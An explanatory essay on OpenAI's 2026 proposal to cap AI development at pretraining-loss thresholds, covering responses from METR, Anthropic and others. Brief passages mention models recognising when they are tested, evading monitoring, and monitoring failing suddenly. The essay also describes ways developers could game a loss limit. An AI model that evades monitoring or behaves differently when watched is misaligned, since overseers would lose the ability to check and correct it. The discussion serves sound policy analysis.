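Testers can look only for dangers they have already thought of, but measuring pretraining loss requires no list of dangers, and a developer can do it before reinforcement learning begins. If surprising abilities tend to appear as loss falls, a low enough loss could itself be a warning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss this way and published the company's figures.

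### OpenAI's case for loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that training a language model amounts to training a compressor. A system that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving likely passages short codes. In his view, most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and to use it in shared safety standards.

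OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column shows the probability that would produce each loss if a model assigned it to each correct token.

| Point on the curve | Loss | Equivalent probability per token |
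|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The last row is about as far below the third as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. Pachocki extrapolated this window from recent progress. He says that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking models' behaviour to get less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

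His remedy is a series of "common limits", set partly by loss and partly by other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They could then continue to the next limit.

### What a sevenfold speed-up implies

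*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A model with a loss of 0.76 would be five or six months away from Pachocki's window at the later rate, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

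The ratio is less certain than the change of direction. METR puts the ratio between 4 and 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is unstable because it involves dividing by a rate close to zero. If loss had fallen by 0.032 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the ratio would be 4.9.

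A chart of loss against time also can't show whether OpenAI found better methods or just paid for larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Ability may not have sped up by the same factor as the fall in loss. If ability rises in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the reducible loss, each 0.01 drop in loss adds more ability the closer loss is to its floor. If the pace changed at a loss of 0.90 and the floor for this code is 0.6, then by the time loss reached 0.76, ability would be rising about 13 times as fast as before the change. With a floor of 0.4, it would be rising about 10 times as fast. OpenAI's chart doesn't show the floor, and if it were above 0.70, no model could reach the window.

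Just after the break, however, the choice of scale makes no difference. If ability were a smooth function of loss alone, it would also have sped up about sevenfold in February 2026, wherever the floor was. Yet Techkoll reports that METR found no break then in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or the METR Capability Index. Unequal units of loss can't explain this mismatch, so either the indexes missed a real gain or ability depends heavily on something besides loss.

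On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models may also improve by making better use of long outputs. A model that makes better use of many reasoning tokens can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss has hardly changed. Both indexes let models use their output tokens flexibly, so they would reflect this kind of progress. On this account, OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of long outputs in different proportions over time.

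The explanation is plausible, but for the indexes to stay on a straight line, gains from better use of long outputs must have happened to slow at about the time that gains from lower loss sped up. Alternatively, the fall in loss may have added little to scores on these benchmarks, which would make loss a poor guide to the abilities they test. Or too many benchmarks may have been near their maximum scores for a recent jump to show.

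### The years when loss barely moved

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Benchmark scores rose enormously over the same years, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models.

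Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with figures that illustrate the problem. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarizes the reply, lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
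| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by 0.002. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much lower loss alone raises scores. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, matching o3's lead over GPT-4o would have required a fall in loss of about 0.06, 30 times the actual difference. The rate also fits 2026 badly, since a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, more than three times the pace of the best models on Epoch AI's public index. The rate comes from only two models, and the two indexes are not identical, but neither problem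 seems large enough to explain such a gap.

The timing of the speed-ups is another difficulty. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, separates the index by company. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when its loss was flat, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, at different times. Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause of the 2024 speed-up, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. None of these three changes would show up in pretraining loss.

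Pachocki's account is compatible with what happened in these years. He says that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, as overfeed.news reports, and he regards the methods added after pretraining as ways to harness intelligence the model already has. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. GPT-4o's pretraining may already have supplied most of what o3 needed.

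Even if that is right about where ability comes from, it is little help as a warning, because the risk arises when a model can use an ability, not when pretraining has made it possible. An alarm set at a loss of 0.87 would not have gone off for any of the four models in the table, including the first reasoning models.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In return for OpenAI's loss curve, he published Anthropic's, which also falls over time. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

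He objects to basing a limit on loss, for three reasons that oaoage summarises. First, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as the table shows. Second, developers could change the loss by altering how they put together a model's training or how they format the evaluation text. Third, if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

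This third objection is harder to answer than the others. A standard test could reduce gaming, and a second measure could cover reinforcement learning. But a limit that held loss constant would give developers more reason to pursue every other route to higher ability, so past data would underestimate how much those routes contribute once the limit took effect.

Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. Evasion and research speedup are closer than loss to what worries him, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but they are much harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitoring might evade the test too, and METR's estimates of how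 far Anthropic's research had sped up ranged from hardly at all to nearly threefold. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that alignment is not yet a firm science.

### Whether the curve can be compared or trusted

Loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the method that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one model's tokeniser splits the code into 250 tokens and the other's into 350, the models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57. Loss per character is 0.20 for both.

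Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that this would distort a common limit. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees answered that the company had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. The arithmetic supports their claim about the adjustment. Davidmanheim also complained that a company making a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs correcting.

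OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, which could also affect the company's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old one. Part of the curve's flat stretch would then be an artefact, hiding an improvement of 0.045 since GPT-4. But this could not explain why o3 scores so much higher than GPT-4o, since both use the same tokeniser.

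Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Ord also points out that the test consists of code and that developers have focused more on code when training recent models. If so, the steep fall since February may partly reflect a change in what OpenAI trains its models on, with less improvement on other kinds of text. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models with similar training might also predict it unusually well.

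The best available check uses models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 such models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the main results hardly changed with the choice of text. This weakens Ord's objection about code but doesn't refute it. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better, so we would expect a strong correlation even if a few developers had moved towards code. The losses of OpenAI's models on ordinary prose, if published, would provide a more direct test.

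### What a limit needs from the link

A limit on pretraining loss requires a ceiling on how capable a model can become if its loss stays above the limit, whatever its developer does afterwards. This is a weaker requirement than a formula that converts loss into ability. OpenAI's reasoning models show that later training can raise that ceiling a long way.

Ivanov estimated how fast benchmark scores rise at a fixed pretraining loss. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted the score on Epoch AI's index from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. The prediction explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) would have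 happened with no improvement in loss.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the most advanced closed models. If a cap held the best models at 160 points today, models at the same loss would reach about 174 two years later. Developers who agreed on a safe cap would therefore have to tighten it over time to keep it safe.

Even "at most halve" may overstate the effect of a cap on loss, because every model in the sample could already reason at length. The estimate therefore leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points at nearly constant loss, more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. If developers found another method as important as reasoning, a cap on loss would not slow the resulting gains.

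The limit also has to be hard to evade. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. One crude way would be to mix 10% random noise, spread evenly over all possible tokens, into the model's predictions. That adds about 0.1 to the loss, enough to move a model from 0.70 to 0.80, but doesn't change which token the model rates most likely. An auditor with access to the model would find this trick quickly. It would be harder to detect a developer leaving text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

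Despite these weaknesses, loss has a practical advantage over tests of ability. A developer can often predict a large model's loss from smaller models before the main training run starts, and can measure it at every checkpoint during the run. A limit on loss could therefore prevent a model from being built, while a benchmark can only be run on a model that already exists. A loss limit also has an advantage over a cap on the compute in each training run, as Tenobrus of METR argued in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Better pretraining methods produce more ability from the same compute, but they also lower the loss, so a limit on loss would account for them.

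### Limits without predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Outsiders had little chance to try, because OpenAI had not published the losses. But Pachocki makes no such prediction for the next window either, and researchers who have identified thresholds for particular tasks in small models did so by looking at results after training. A label such as "groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76" therefore describes what happened, but doesn't establish that another developer's model would gain the same ability at an equivalent loss.

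A limit can still be useful without such predictions if its purpose is to slow progress until oversight improves. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting how much compute companies use to improve AI capabilities, including for research, without forecasting which capabilities would appear. Their definition of restricted work has to meet three conditions. Restricting the work must slow progress substantially, the rule must still work when companies relabel their activities, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather restrict some harmless work than allow harmful work.

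Loss meets the third condition well once developers use the same test and tokeniser adjustment. It meets the second poorly and, if Ivanov is right, about half of the first. Stein-Perlman adds that a limit on training particular models would let better methods accumulate, and these could be used as soon as the limit was lifted or someone stole them. He prefers caps on compute or enforced delays before companies deploy new models.

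Pachocki's proposal still requires some prediction. Before crossing a limit at 0.70, developers would have to show that they could monitor a model with a loss below 0.70, but they could test their methods only on models with a loss above it. If monitoring fails gradually as loss falls, they could set limits close together and check again after each one. At the recent pace, models would reach a new limit about every seven weeks if the limits were 0.02 apart. To stay equally cautious, developers would have to set the limits closer together as loss fell, because with a floor of 0.6, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would add about three times as much ability as going from 0.90 to 0.88. If monitoring can fail suddenly, as it might when a model learns to recognise that someone is watching it, no spacing would guarantee a warning.
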